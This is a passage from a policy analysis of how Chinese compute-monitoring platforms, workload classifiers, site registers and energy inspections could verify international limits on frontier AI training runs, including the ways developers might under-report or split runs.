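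*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recognising frontier training by the number of chips, their steady throughput near the peak and the pattern of traffic between them. Sensors on the chips or on network switches could measure these. Numerical precision is a less reliable indicator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers already train large models with 8-bit numbers, which people often associate with inference.

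### What real clusters look like

The best public data on a Chinese developer's clusters are now three years old. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) covers two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 Nvidia A100s in total, from March to August 2023. In the newer cluster, pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94% of the chip time. Evaluation jobs, which test a model during development, made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of the chip time. An inspector who counted jobs instead of measuring chip time would have wrongly concluded that the cluster mostly tested models.

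Although a training run can take weeks, fewer than 5% of the jobs lasted more than a day, which the researchers attributed to frequent failures in pre-training. Jobs that ended because a link between chips failed had run for about 14 hours on average. Engineers then resumed the run from its last checkpoint as a new job. These restarts would not affect Xiamen's records, which track tenants rather than jobs.

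Median GPU utilisation was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other, compared with 4% in a 2020 Alibaba trace that mixed training with serving. But the Alibaba jobs were small and predate large language models. The Shanghai laboratory served its models from a separate cluster that the study left out, so the study does not show whether a busy chatbot service would look different.

Network use was surprisingly low for work that depends on communication. In the older cluster, the network cards were idle more than 60% of the time and rarely used over a quarter of their bandwidth when active, so their average use would seldom have passed 10%. Because training traffic between servers comes in short bursts, a tenant could be training even if Xiamen's records showed low hourly network use.

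Even with this monitoring, the researchers sorted jobs into types by the division that submitted them and by metadata such as job names. They could trust the names, so they did not need to infer the type from sensor readings.

### Work that falls on both sides of the line

Pre-training is the easiest kind of training to recognise. Reinforcement learning is harder. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and the chips then update the weights. Generating the answers is the same kind of work as serving users, and it can take a large share of the run. Developers can also do it on separate chips that never update any weights.

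When a finished model generates synthetic text to train a later model, its chips may run at full load for weeks without any users. In an hourly record, this looks like training. A sensor that could recognise weight updates would correctly label it inference, even though the output is used to train a new model.

An inspector would therefore need a rule about which of this work counts before trying to detect it. California's total includes reinforcement learning. If it also covers the answers a model generates during that process, an inspector who classified every chip correctly as training or inference could still undercount the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become unreliable as the two converge. *Beyond Training* (2026) attributes the focus on training to a period when developers created new capabilities through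 training.

### Experiments in classifying workloads

The early experiments aimed to help data centres run more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released sensor data from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster and invited others to identify the model behind each one. All the jobs were training runs, so the task was to tell apart 26 model designs, such as variants of image classifiers. The organisers' best attempt used a random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote on the answer. They gave it 28 numbers describing how seven sensor signals varied together over a minute. Its accuracy was highest on data from the middle of a job and about 11 percentage points lower on the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the model.

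In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work, as verifying a limit would require. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine standard readings, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The classifier worked almost as well with five seconds of data as with thirty. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on types of chip absent from its training data, provided that the data covered a variety of other types.

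Training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one, because exchanging results leaves traces on every chip. However, the largest tests used eight chips, and a frontier run uses thousands. The classifier mislabeled about 3% of readings from other work as training, so checking 1,000 chips that were not training would raise about 30 false alarms in any given window. Repeated checks would remove chance errors, but not errors caused by a workload that always resembles training. When the experimenters disguised training, the classifier detected less than half of it in the hardest case.

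The method also relies on readings that the machine's owner could alter, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware protects the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the chip's own readings by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the program changes the model's weights, which has no equivalent in inference. Memory speed limits this phase, so the chip draws less power.

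Kimpson and colleagues use the power draw of the whole data centre instead of individual chips. Their software searches it for the one-second rhythm and tracks that rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It detects a regular schedule rather than training specifically, so large batches of offline inference could set it off. They tested it only on simulated power data.

| Experiment | Readings | What it separates | Result |
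|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Nine a second from 7 sensors on each chip, for 60 seconds | 26 model designs, all in training | Up to 93% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | One a second from 9 counters on each chip, for 5 to 30 seconds | Training from all other work | 98% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million a second from a probe on one chip, for 5 seconds | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
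| Kimpson and colleagues | At least two a second from one meter for the site, for 5 minutes | A large training run from inference | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms (simulated) |

These experiments used only Nvidia chips. The physical differences between training and inference should also exist on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a classifier for those chips would need its own tests.

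### What survives an hourly average

Xiamen's data centres send six averages an hour for each tenant. Rahman and Tajdari's method would collect 32,400 readings an hour from each chip, or 32.4 million for a tenant with 1,000 chips. None of the classifiers in the table has been shown to work on data nearly as coarse as hourly averages.

Hourly averaging hides the rhythm of the training steps. Averaging over T seconds shrinks a cycle that repeats f times a second to at most 1/(πfT) of its original size. For a one-second cycle and an hourly average, that is about 1/11,300, so a 30% swing in power becomes a ripple of less than 0.003 percentage points. Even averaging over one second, instead of taking instant readings, cut the detection rate from nearly 100% to about a third in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. The one-minute readings in the Guangxi draft would lose the rhythm too.

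Checkpoints are also hard to see in hourly records. If a run pauses for 30 seconds four times an hour, each hourly GPU rate is about three points lower, so the record shows a steady 92% instead of a steady 95%. Developers are also making the pauses shorter. The Shanghai laboratory saved its checkpoints in the background, which made saving between 3.6 and 58.7 times as fast. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes filling the pauses with inference jobs to steady the load on the grid, so the dips might disappear from a site's power data even if its operator is honest.

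Two signs of training remain: a high, flat load that continues through nights and weekends for weeks, and a sudden drop across all the tenant's chips at once. The drop occurs because one server's failure stops an entire lockstep run, whereas a chatbot service loses only that server and carries on. The Shanghai laboratory's typical restart after a server failure took about 21 minutes, enough to cut a tenant's average load for that hour by a third. Faster recovery weakens the second sign, and China Telecom has already cut its own restarts to minutes.

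Neither feature is conclusive. Synthetic data generation and long scientific simulations also produce a flat load. An ordinary chatbot can look flat too, because the GPU rate counts a chip answering one user as just as busy as a chip answering a hundred. Xiamen's platform receives only average levels, which the second stage of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does not use, partly because a disguised program can imitate them.

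The tenant average can also hide a run inside a larger business. Suppose an internet company leases 100,000 P and trains on 30,000 P of it at a constant GPU rate of 95%. The other 70,000 P serve a chatbot, with a rate that ranges from 40% at night to 90% in the evening. The company's hourly average then ranges from about 57% to 92%, which looks like a popular service with a daily cycle. An inspector could still use the quietest hour to set a ceiling on the size of any run that never paused. If the chips were of similar speed, that ceiling would be about 57,000 P, almost twice the size of the actual run.

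Xiamen's form also does not show how many chips worked together, because it does not identify jobs. Data centres could keep much better records. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster where researchers matched each second of chip readings to a job in the scheduler's records, after consulting the cluster's users about privacy and letting them opt out. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a monitoring tool for a university cluster that records the traffic between chips and the use of tensor cores, and is designed to run for months on hundreds of chips.

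### Relying on what tenants declare

A platform could ask tenants what they are doing instead of inferring it. Xiamen's contract codes identify only the tenant's sector, while the Guangxi draft would record a job type. An honest declaration would distinguish cases that sensors can't, such as whether a flat load came from a simulation or a language model, but a developer that wanted to hide a run would declare something else.

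Some false declarations would be easy to spot from the records that Xiamen collects. For example, a company might declare an education service and lease 43,000 P for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% of peak speed. An education service has little use for that much capacity, and its load should fall at night and during school holidays. The platform would show the lease's size and dates, and GPU utilization that never fell. An inspector could reasonably ask for the job logs, although the company might reply that it was generating lessons in bulk.

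If a large AI company declared that the same capacity was for a chatbot service, the size of the lease would raise no suspicion, and a flat GPU rate would prove little. Detecting a false declaration takes faster measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test of one such method on a single H200. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of the chip's current while it ran the declared inference or sat idle, with no examples of training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

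An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. The method also flagged scientific computing almost always, so an inspector would still have to find out what the chip had been running.

The method depends heavily on the quality of the first recordings. When Kimpson left out one type of declared work, the system raised an alarm whenever the chip did that work, so the mistake was obvious. But when a small amount of training got into the recordings, the system could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. With recordings from one day, the system also flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days. The experiment used one chip running one small model. A Chinese data centre with hundreds of tenants would need recordings of every kind of work they declared, and Kimpson did not test how the effort of making them would grow.

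## Capacity outside the platforms and runs split across them

Classifiers and declarations are useful only for machines that a platform covers. By the summer of 2026, about two-fifths of China's AI computing capacity was outside the NDRC's monitoring platform. How much this matters for a limit depends on the size of the unmonitored capacity relative to what one large training run needs.

### How many runs would fit in the gap

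A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43,000 P at an MFU of 30%.

On 29 August 2026, a National Data Administration official announced that China had 2.45 million P of intelligent computing capacity at the end of July and that the national platform monitored 1.45 million P (高 and 向, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). The table compares these figures with those CGTN reported in the spring.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
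|---|---|---|
| National capacity | 1.88 million P | 2.45 million P |
| Monitored capacity | 1.37 million P | 1.45 million P |
| Capacity outside the platform | 0.51 million P | 1.00 million P |
| One run as a share of national capacity | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| One run as a share of monitored capacity | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Runs that would fit outside the platform | 12 | 23 |

The gap nearly doubled between the two dates. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives MIIT's total for the end of September as 2.592 million P. The platform probably added some capacity after August, but if it added none, the gap was 1.14 million P, enough for 27 runs.

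These totals are rough. Together with the June figure, they imply that China installed 265,000 P in July and only 142,000 P in the next two months. The two agencies may count differently, so the gap could easily be wrong by 100,000 P, more than two runs would need.

To rule out even one hidden run by counting capacity alone, officials would need to monitor more than 98% of the national total. That share will rise as the total grows. Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of CCID, a research institute under MIIT, expects AI computing capacity to approach 10 million P by 2030, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. The same run would then use about 0.4% of national capacity, so officials would need to monitor more than 99.5%.

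The missing capacity could support at most 23 runs, and the realistic number is much lower. That capacity is spread over many sites with different makes of chip, and much of it is already busy with other work. A developer would need 43,000 P of compatible chips, in one place or at sites with very good links between them. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses a figure of 353 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each of Huawei's Ascend chips, so the developer would need about 121,000 of them, more than the 100,000 chips in the Sugon 8000.

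A limit of 10^25 FLOP would be much harder to verify. A 90-day run of that size needs only 4,300 P, so the missing capacity could in principle support 233 such runs at once. Each would need about 4,300 H100s or 12,000 Ascend chips, which a single ordinary AI data centre can hold.

### What stays outside

Most of the capacity that the platform does not monitor is in the areas that planners chose for data centres. According to 高 and 向, the eight hubs and three newer zones, which coordinate data centres with power supply, hold more than 85% of national capacity. Everywhere else in China has less than 370,000 P in total, so the hubs and zones contain more than 630,000 P of the unmonitored capacity.

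**Company-owned clusters** probably account for much of the gap, since their owners have little spare capacity to list and MIIT's interconnection action plan seems to leave out chips that a company keeps for itself. According to the nodes' construction plan, an interconnection node also collects monitoring data through gateways that read compute identifiers, so it could not monitor a cluster without an identifier.

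There is little public evidence on which large cloud companies report. More than 20 scheduling bodies joined the NDRC's test platform in August 2026, and Guizhou's provincial broadcaster named four of them:

- the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- China Mobile's cloud company
- China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud
- Guizhou Big Data Group

All four are state bodies or state-owned companies. Private cloud companies may be among the others, but a company that joins to place customers' jobs does not necessarily report its own training clusters.

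Alibaba is a partial exception. In April 2026 its cloud company and China Telecom's Guangdong branch opened a cluster of 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips in Shaoguan, etnet reported, and put its capacity on sale in the telecom operator's online "computing supermarket". Small companies can rent a single card by the hour. Officials can learn the cluster's existence, location and chip type from a sales listing, but not how much Alibaba uses for itself.

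**Sites outside the hubs** are a smaller gap, and MIIT's separate platform may cover some of them, since its provincial links should reach places that the NDRC's system does not. 林 acknowledged that the industry had lacked a clear count of its resources and that monitoring had been slow, and reported that the platform had since gathered billions of monitoring records. But nobody has published how much of the NDRC's missing million P appears in those records.

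**Military and classified systems** may be missing from the announced total for national capacity, because the announcements do not specify whether it includes them. If they are missing, subtracting monitored capacity from the total leaves them out, and unmonitored capacity is larger than a million P.

**Capacity rented abroad**, which Chinese frontier developers use heavily, is also missing from both numbers. A Chinese platform could monitor every chip in China and still have no record of a run on foreign machines. An inspector would need the foreign data centre's records, so verifying the limit would depend on the cooperation of the country where the chips are.

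### One run under several names

A platform that covers every site can still miss a run if the run is split into pieces in its records. This can happen without intent to deceive, because corporate groups commonly put research, cloud services and regional offices in separate companies, each with its own social credit code.

Suppose a group's research company uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, and its cloud company uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but a platform that adds up usage by credit code would show two tenants, each below it.

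Adding up all the group's computing would catch this case, but the total is only an upper bound on the compute used for its largest model. A large internet group might use 10^26 FLOP in a year on a hundred unrelated models, none of which comes near a limit. For a closer estimate, an inspector would need to know who owns each company and which model each job was for. Company registers may not reveal a partnership between two independent developers, and neither Xiamen's reporting format nor Guangxi's identifies the model.

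Records kept by site cause a similar problem. If a developer trains for 45 days at one data centre and continues for 45 days at another, each centre correctly reports half the run. Operators already have ordinary reasons to move work. In July 2026, Shanghai's state grid company asked 16 data centres to cut their power use during a summer peak and tested methods that included transferring computing to other regions, etnet reported. A city platform in Shanghai would record a fall in load that day, and one in the city that received the work would record a rise, but neither set of records would connect the two.

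Officials could link the two parts of a split run if both cities recorded the same tenant code and passed it to the national platform. If a run moved from a city with Xiamen's format to one with Guangxi's, the tenant's name might appear in only one city's records.

Chip hours at the Shaoguan cluster are also hard to count because two companies are involved in one set of chips. A customer might rent from China Telecom's marketplace while Alibaba Cloud provides the software. An official could count the same hours twice if both companies report the customer, or miss them entirely if each company expects the other to report.

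### Training one model in several places

Training at two sites at once is much harder than moving a run from one site to the other, because the chips have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. The Shaoguan cluster has an end-to-end network delay of about 4 microseconds, while light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre, more than 1,200 times as long.

Bandwidth can be a worse obstacle than delay. Suppose two sites each train a copy of a model with a trillion parameters and store the correction to each parameter in 16 bits. After every step, each site has to send the other 2 trillion bytes. This takes 40 seconds over a single channel of 400 gigabits per second, the speed of the lines that United Daily News describes between Wuhan and other cities in Hubei. If the computation for each step takes one second, the chips would spend nearly all their time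 waiting.

Engineers can install many more channels to keep the sites synchronised. Google has reported that it trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, across several of its data centres connected by its own network. Each site can also train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With an exchange every 1,000 steps, the 40-second wait in the example would take up only about 4% of the time. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

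The second approach has worked on a small scale over very long distances. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), from the American start-up Prime Intellect, describes a model with ten billion parameters that was trained across three continents on up to 14 servers, with 112 H100s in total. The servers kept 83% of their normal training speed when they were spread around the world and 96% when they were all in the United States. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold, so it is weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger.

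Chinese operators' projects to split training runs were still short-distance trials at the end of 2025, according to CAICT. The network is improving faster than the methods for split training. HK01 reports that Pengcheng Laboratory plans a direct optical line of about 1,000 km between Shenzhen and Guizhou, with four channels in each fibre. The laboratory says the line is meant to move computing work between east and west. It could also carry the traffic of a split training run, but HK01 mentions no plan to test that.

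Splitting a run slows it down and takes engineering effort. If a 10^26 run kept 83% of its speed, as Prime Intellect's did, it would need about 52,000 P instead of 43,000 P to finish in 90 days. It would also still need large sites. Even with no loss of speed, the developer would need 13 sites of 10,000 Ascend chips each, or five sites of 10,000 H100s each.

At least for now, split training matters less for a limit of 10^26 than the corporate divisions do, because it requires rare engineering skill and many large sites, whereas separate legal entities are already a normal part of business. For a limit of 10^25, the distance between sites mostly doesn't matter, since one site is enough.

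### Why large clusters are hard to hide

One argument that the gap in coverage is harmless is that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs a building that many people know about. According to Interfax, China had only 52 AI computing sites with more than 10,000 chips each at the end of September 2026. They are also close together. Inner Mongolia alone had 297,000 P of AI capacity in May, about a seventh of the national total, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

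At 10 kW for each server of eight H100s, a site with 43,000 P would draw about 54 MW, or about 65 MW with cooling and other equipment at the efficiency that planners require of new data centres in the hubs. The run would use 140 million kWh in 90 days. In Inner Mongolia, where data centres pay about 0.33 yuan per kWh, the electricity would cost 46 million yuan, compared with more than 105 million yuan around Beijing or Shanghai. Lower electricity prices give owners a reason to build where the authorities expect them to.

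The grid company knows its large customers even if they keep their chips off every computing platform, because they still have to arrange a connection and pay for electricity. Alibaba's data centres were among those that took part in the Shanghai test, which cut demand by up to 97.8 MW.

A large cluster also needs approvals. The government's action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, steers new large centres towards the hub clusters. It requires officials to strictly review each project's energy efficiency and punish owners who break the rules when building. Provincial energy departments must survey how much energy their data centres consume and what equipment uses it. Several government departments should have records of a large cluster by the time it opens.

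These arguments are strong for the largest sites, but each has exceptions. A dedicated line supplies wind and solar power to one state-level cluster in Inner Mongolia without using the public grid. The project's first phase can deliver more than 700 million kWh a year, an average of 80 MW, which would be enough for the 65 MW site. The cluster is a showpiece that state television has filmed, and the energy company that runs the project would have its own records. But an inspector who checked only the grid company's customer list would miss the cluster.

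Large clusters can also be physically small. The Sugon 8000 fits its 100,000 chips into 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). It uses immersion cooling, in which a liquid carries heat away from the chips, so it needs little of the bulky air-conditioning equipment that makes a conventional data centre easy to recognise. Its builders publicised it widely, but a similar cluster built without publicity might look like an ordinary building in satellite pictures.

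Some data centres also escape the approval system. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) describes rumours that the NDRC and MIIT had circulated guidance restricting which data centres local governments may build, because Beijing did not want them built without approval. Under the greener data centre plan, officials are also to continue their campaign against cryptocurrency mining in data centres. The miners' survival suggests that small sites can escape notice, which matters more for a limit of 10^25. It does not show that a 65 MW site could, because miners usually need far less power than a frontier training run.

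### What a register of sites would catch

A complete list of sites, with each one's owner, location, power supply and chips but no data on use, would be most useful when an inspector found a site that was not on it. Failing to register would itself be the violation, so the inspector would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model there. A visit is enough to establish that a building is full of AI chips, but it may be impossible to prove what the chips did months earlier.

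The list would also let the inspector rule out small sites. A site running at its full 16-bit peak all year needs about 3,200 P (roughly 3,200 H100s or 9,000 Ascend chips) to perform 10^26 FLOP. The 52 sites with more than 10,000 chips would therefore include nearly every Ascend site that could break the limit alone in a year, but would miss smaller sites with faster chips that could also break it. The list should therefore rank sites by P instead of chip count. It would probably still be short enough for inspectors to visit every site. One team visiting a site a week could see all 52 in a year.

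For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would fall to about 320 P, and the list would be much longer. MIIT's 2025 registration rule already covered smaller sites, down to those with enough power for about 200 H100s. A site below that size could perform at most 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision. Training with 8-bit numbers could double this to just over 10^25 FLOP, and newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power, so the ministry would have to lower its threshold over time.

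Adding up the ceilings of all the sites that belong to one corporate group would partly solve the problem of divided records. If the group's chips together could not have performed 10^26 FLOP, it does not matter how the group divided the work among its sites. The total would have to include capacity that the group rented from others, which a list of owners leaves out.

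## Whether the records can be trusted

A register of sites would let an inspector calculate the most computing that each owner's chips could have done, but the owners would fill it in themselves. They also supply the usage records that the platforms collect. A company that had broken a limit would have good reason to send false records, so it matters who controls each figure before a ministry receives it and who else could check it.

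### From the chip to the ministry

An hourly GPU rate like those in Xiamen's daily report goes through at least six steps between the chip and a national total, and the data centre normally controls the first four.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | Software on the server records how long each chip was busy | The data centre, or a tenant that manages its own servers |
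| 2. Averaging | A monitoring system combines the readings for each tenant and hour | The data centre |
| 3. Reporting | A program writes the averages into a message | The data centre |
| 4. Signing | The same program encrypts and signs the message | The data centre |
| 5. Receiving | The city platform checks the sender and the format, then stores the figures | Whoever runs the city platform |
| 6. Passing on | Provincial and national platforms receive the figures or a summary of them | Local officials, then the ministry |

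The sample program in Xiamen's specification dates its figures to the previous day, so a centre would have time to review and change them before sending. The GPU rates in the sample are typed into the code. A real centre would presumably connect the program to its monitoring system, but the platform could not distinguish measured numbers from typed ones.

The platform's error codes cover problems such as missing fields, a failed identity check, an unknown resource pool or a timeout, but none covers an implausible figure. If a centre reported 10% for a cluster that had run at 95%, the platform would return a success message.

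Steps 5 and 6 involve local governments, which have their own reasons to adjust figures. Caixin's *China Auditor Exposes Local Governments Faking Debt Cleanups* (2026) reports that the national auditor found some local governments had used deceptive tactics to mask billions of yuan in hidden debt. Debt matters far more to a local government than computing statistics do, so this is only weak evidence that they would falsify computing records. Still, an inspector would be wise to ask for the city's original records as well as the national summary.

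### What the signature proves

Xiamen's centres encrypt their figures with SM4, a Chinese national cipher. The program then joins the centre's ID, the time, the encrypted figures and a secret key into one string and runs it through SM3, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing one character of the text changes the code. The platform has the same secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare its code with the one it received.

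A match shows that the sender had the key and that nobody without it altered the figures in transit. The specification also requires each message to carry a unique request number and suggests that it expire after five minutes, which together stop an outsider from recording a message and sending it again.

None of this shows whether the centre measured the figures correctly, because SM3 produces a valid code for any figure the centre enters, whether it is the true 95% or a false 10%.

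The shared key would also make disputes harder to settle. With an ordinary digital signature, only the sender has the signing key, so a third party can establish who signed. In Xiamen the platform has the key too, so its staff could produce a validly signed report that the centre never sent. A centre accused of lying could claim that this had happened, and a foreign inspector could not tell from the code alone whether it had.

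Under the specification's formula, the signature does not cover the contract files that centres upload. The encrypted connection protects these files in transit, but someone could later replace one on the platform without invalidating the signature.

### Reasons to report high and reasons to report low

Nearly all the present incentives favour high occupancy figures. The government's 2024 action plan for greener data centres set a national target of at least 60% rack occupancy by the end of 2025. It also tightened the 50% rule, so that officials should in principle plan no new clusters or large data centres in a city where data centres open for a year or more have an overall occupancy below 50%. A city with 10,000 such racks, 4,700 of them in use, is 300 short of that threshold. It could close the gap by reporting empty racks as full, or by filling them with old servers, in which case the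 reported figure would be accurate. The officials who want the next project may also oversee the platform that collects the figures.

Subsidies can also encourage inflated records. Many local governments issue compute vouchers, which refund part of a customer's spending on computing power. *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, identifies inflated consumption as a loophole in the supervision of these vouchers. Yicai reported Liaoning's terms in October 2026, and SMM (2026), a metals-market information service, compared several other schemes.

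| Place | Total budget | Share of cost refunded | Most one organisation can claim in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan a year | Not given | Not given | 虎嗅网 |
| Guiyang | 140 million yuan | Up to 30% | Not given | 虎嗅网 |
| Wuhan | 100 million yuan | Not given | Not given | 虎嗅网 |
| Liaoning | Not given | Up to 30% | 2 million yuan | Yicai |
| Heilongjiang | Not given | Up to 50% | 4 million yuan | SMM |
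| Langfang (draft) | Up to 10 million yuan a year | 50% | 1 million yuan | SMM |

Liaoning refunds a share of actual spending under a contract. If a customer and a supplier inflated a 1 million yuan contract to 2 million and the supplier returned the extra payment, they would have an extra 300,000 yuan to share. The supplier must have at least 50 P installed and be registered on the provincial platform, so the false contract could also end up in official computing data.

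Voucher fraud would mostly distort the records of small customers. A customer reaches Liaoning's voucher cap with a contract of about 6.7 million yuan, which is less than a million euros. The Commission estimates that a training run at the European threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

Listed companies have a different reason to exaggerate, since announcing large computing contracts can raise their share prices. In October 2026, the financial news agency Cailianshe (财联社) reported that share prices had jumped when companies announced contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of yuan, and that most of those contracts had not been honoured.

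A developer close to a limit on training runs would instead want the records to show lower GPU utilisation, fewer leased P or more names on the lease. Whether it could get such records depends on who runs the data centre. An independent provider bills for the capacity it leases and may need high occupancy to expand, so the developer would have to pay it to under-report, and its invoices would still contradict the low figures. A developer that trains on its own machines sends the report itself and issues no invoices, so nobody at the data centre has a reason to oppose a false report.

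### Audits so far

As of October 2026, no auditor or court appears to have published a case involving compute vouchers. 虎嗅网 gives no example or sum for the loophole it describes, although the three city programmes in the table total 840 million yuan.

The closest audited parallel is the national programme that subsidises consumers who trade in old goods. By early August 2025, ten of the 31 provincial-level regions had published their annual reports on public spending, and Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China’s Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) reported that local audits had found millions of yuan in improper claims. Most of the voucher schemes are newer, and auditors may not have reached them yet, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that compute records are honest.

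### The ministry's quality checks

MIIT's January 2026 notice on automated monitoring lists a mechanism for verifying data quality among its main tasks. State television's report on the notice does not describe how the mechanism works, how often anyone would use it or what would happen to a company that failed. Shanghai's notice on the 2025 census also promises a system for tracing bad data and holding companies accountable, but does not describe it.

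Automation will remove some errors, since staff will no longer copy figures into forms. It doesn't change who controls the source of the figures.

Software could still catch careless falsification. In Xiamen's sample message, the GPU rates of two imaginary customers move between 42% and 95% over 24 hours, yet both customers use exactly 42.3% of their network bandwidth and 65% of their video memory every hour. That doesn't matter in a sample, but the same pattern in a real report would suggest that somebody had made up the numbers. A developer trying to hide a frontier model could easily generate more convincing ones.

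### Energy inspections

China also inspects data centres for energy efficiency, and these inspections have a stronger legal basis than the computing platforms. Shanghai's 2025 inspection notice cites the national Energy Conservation Law. A company still has to comply if it stays off every scheduling platform.

In 2026 the ministry told local authorities to inspect, in principle, all companies in the listed industries by the end of 2027, and computing facilities are on the list. According to *China Electronics News* (中国电子报, 2026), local authorities must publish the names of violators and may bring in outside specialists.

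Shanghai's 2026 notice shows how this works in practice:

1. The city publishes the names of the companies it will review.
2. Each company checks itself against the standards and sends in a report, on paper, with its official stamp. The notice is dated 11 August and the deadline was 11 September.
3. Officials review the reports and choose some sites to visit.
4. They pursue suspected violations under the law. The notice forbids companies to conceal, forge, alter or fabricate data.

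Shanghai's inspection list has 94 computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks, and 17 others that officials selected for a separate review of the sector. It includes buildings in Alibaba and Tencent projects and two at the AI computing centre of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. The city's scheduling platform managed only about a sixth of Shanghai's AI capacity in January 2026, so the list may well include large private clusters that the platform does not manage.

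The 800-rack threshold is also low enough to be useful for a limit of 10^26 FLOP. At 2.5 kW per standard rack, 800 racks equal 2 MW, enough for about 1,600 H100s. Running at their 16-bit peak for a year, those chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit. Training with 8-bit numbers could bring them up to the limit. But a site with only 160 standard racks could reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the 800-rack list would leave it out.

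The inspections measure energy efficiency and don't check what the machines compute, so a site could train a forbidden model and still pass. MIIT's 2024 manual for data-centre inspections covers which energy to count and how to calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. However, an inspector who already has the right to see a site's electricity records could compare them with its reported GPU use.

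### Checking a report against the meter

Suppose a company owns 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, about 7,900 P. It trains a model for 90 days with its chips busy 95% of the time, but reports a GPU rate of 10%. A server draws 10 kW at full load. Assume that it draws 3 kW when idle, that power rises linearly with the GPU rate in between, and that the site's PUE is 1.2, the most planners allow for new projects in the hubs.

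| | As reported (10%) | Actual (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the servers | 3.7 MW | 9.65 MW |
| Power of the whole site | 4.4 MW | 11.6 MW |
| Electricity over 90 days | 9.6 million kWh | 25 million kWh |
| Training compute | At most 6 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at an MFU of 30% |

The false report puts the company under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure is nearly twice the limit. The electricity bill is 2.6 times what it would be if the report were accurate.

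Even with reasonable changes to the assumptions, the inspector would see far more electricity use than the report could explain. If an idle server drew 4 kW, the expected electricity would rise to 11.9 million kWh. If the training run drew only 7.5 kW per server because the chips spent much of their time waiting, the meter would show 19.4 million kWh.

The company might also claim that its servers had used only 8 million kWh, to match the false GPU rate. But its bill would still show 25 million kWh, giving a PUE of about 3.1, high enough to attract an energy inspection. The efficiency rules therefore make the electricity harder to hide, unless the company can point to other equipment that used it.

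The comparison would not reveal a smaller lie. If the company reported 85% instead of 95%, the expected electricity would be 23.2 million kWh, only 7% below the meter reading. An error of 0.1 in the PUE would change the expected electricity by more than that.

The method also works less well in a shared building. The unexplained load in the example averages about 7 MW, which is only 7% of the total on a campus that draws 100 MW. The inspector would therefore need a meter for the cluster alone, but the meters inside a site usually belong to its owner. The main meter is better evidence because the grid company reads it for billing. Under the 2024 action plan, provincial market regulators must also review the energy metering of data centres that count as major energy users.

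Meter readings also can't show whether a company has misreported who is using the capacity or what they are using it for. If a company reported the true 95% but divided the capacity among three subsidiaries, or described the work as a chatbot service, its electricity bill would still match its report.

National electricity totals are no use for this purpose. Computing facilities used 170 billion kWh in 2025, about 1.6% of the country's electricity, according to *China Electronics News*. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP in the previous section would use 140 million kWh, less than 0.1% of that. Most of the 170 billion kWh probably went to ordinary servers, since all 1.88 million P of AI capacity that China had in March 2026 would use only about 25 billion kWh if it ran all year with the efficiency of H100s.

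Contracts are a weaker check than electricity use. The contracts Cailianshe described show that a signed agreement does not mean anyone used the machines. Proof of payment, which Liaoning's officials would presumably need before refunding a share of the cost, is better evidence. A developer that uses its own cluster has no such contract or proof of payment.

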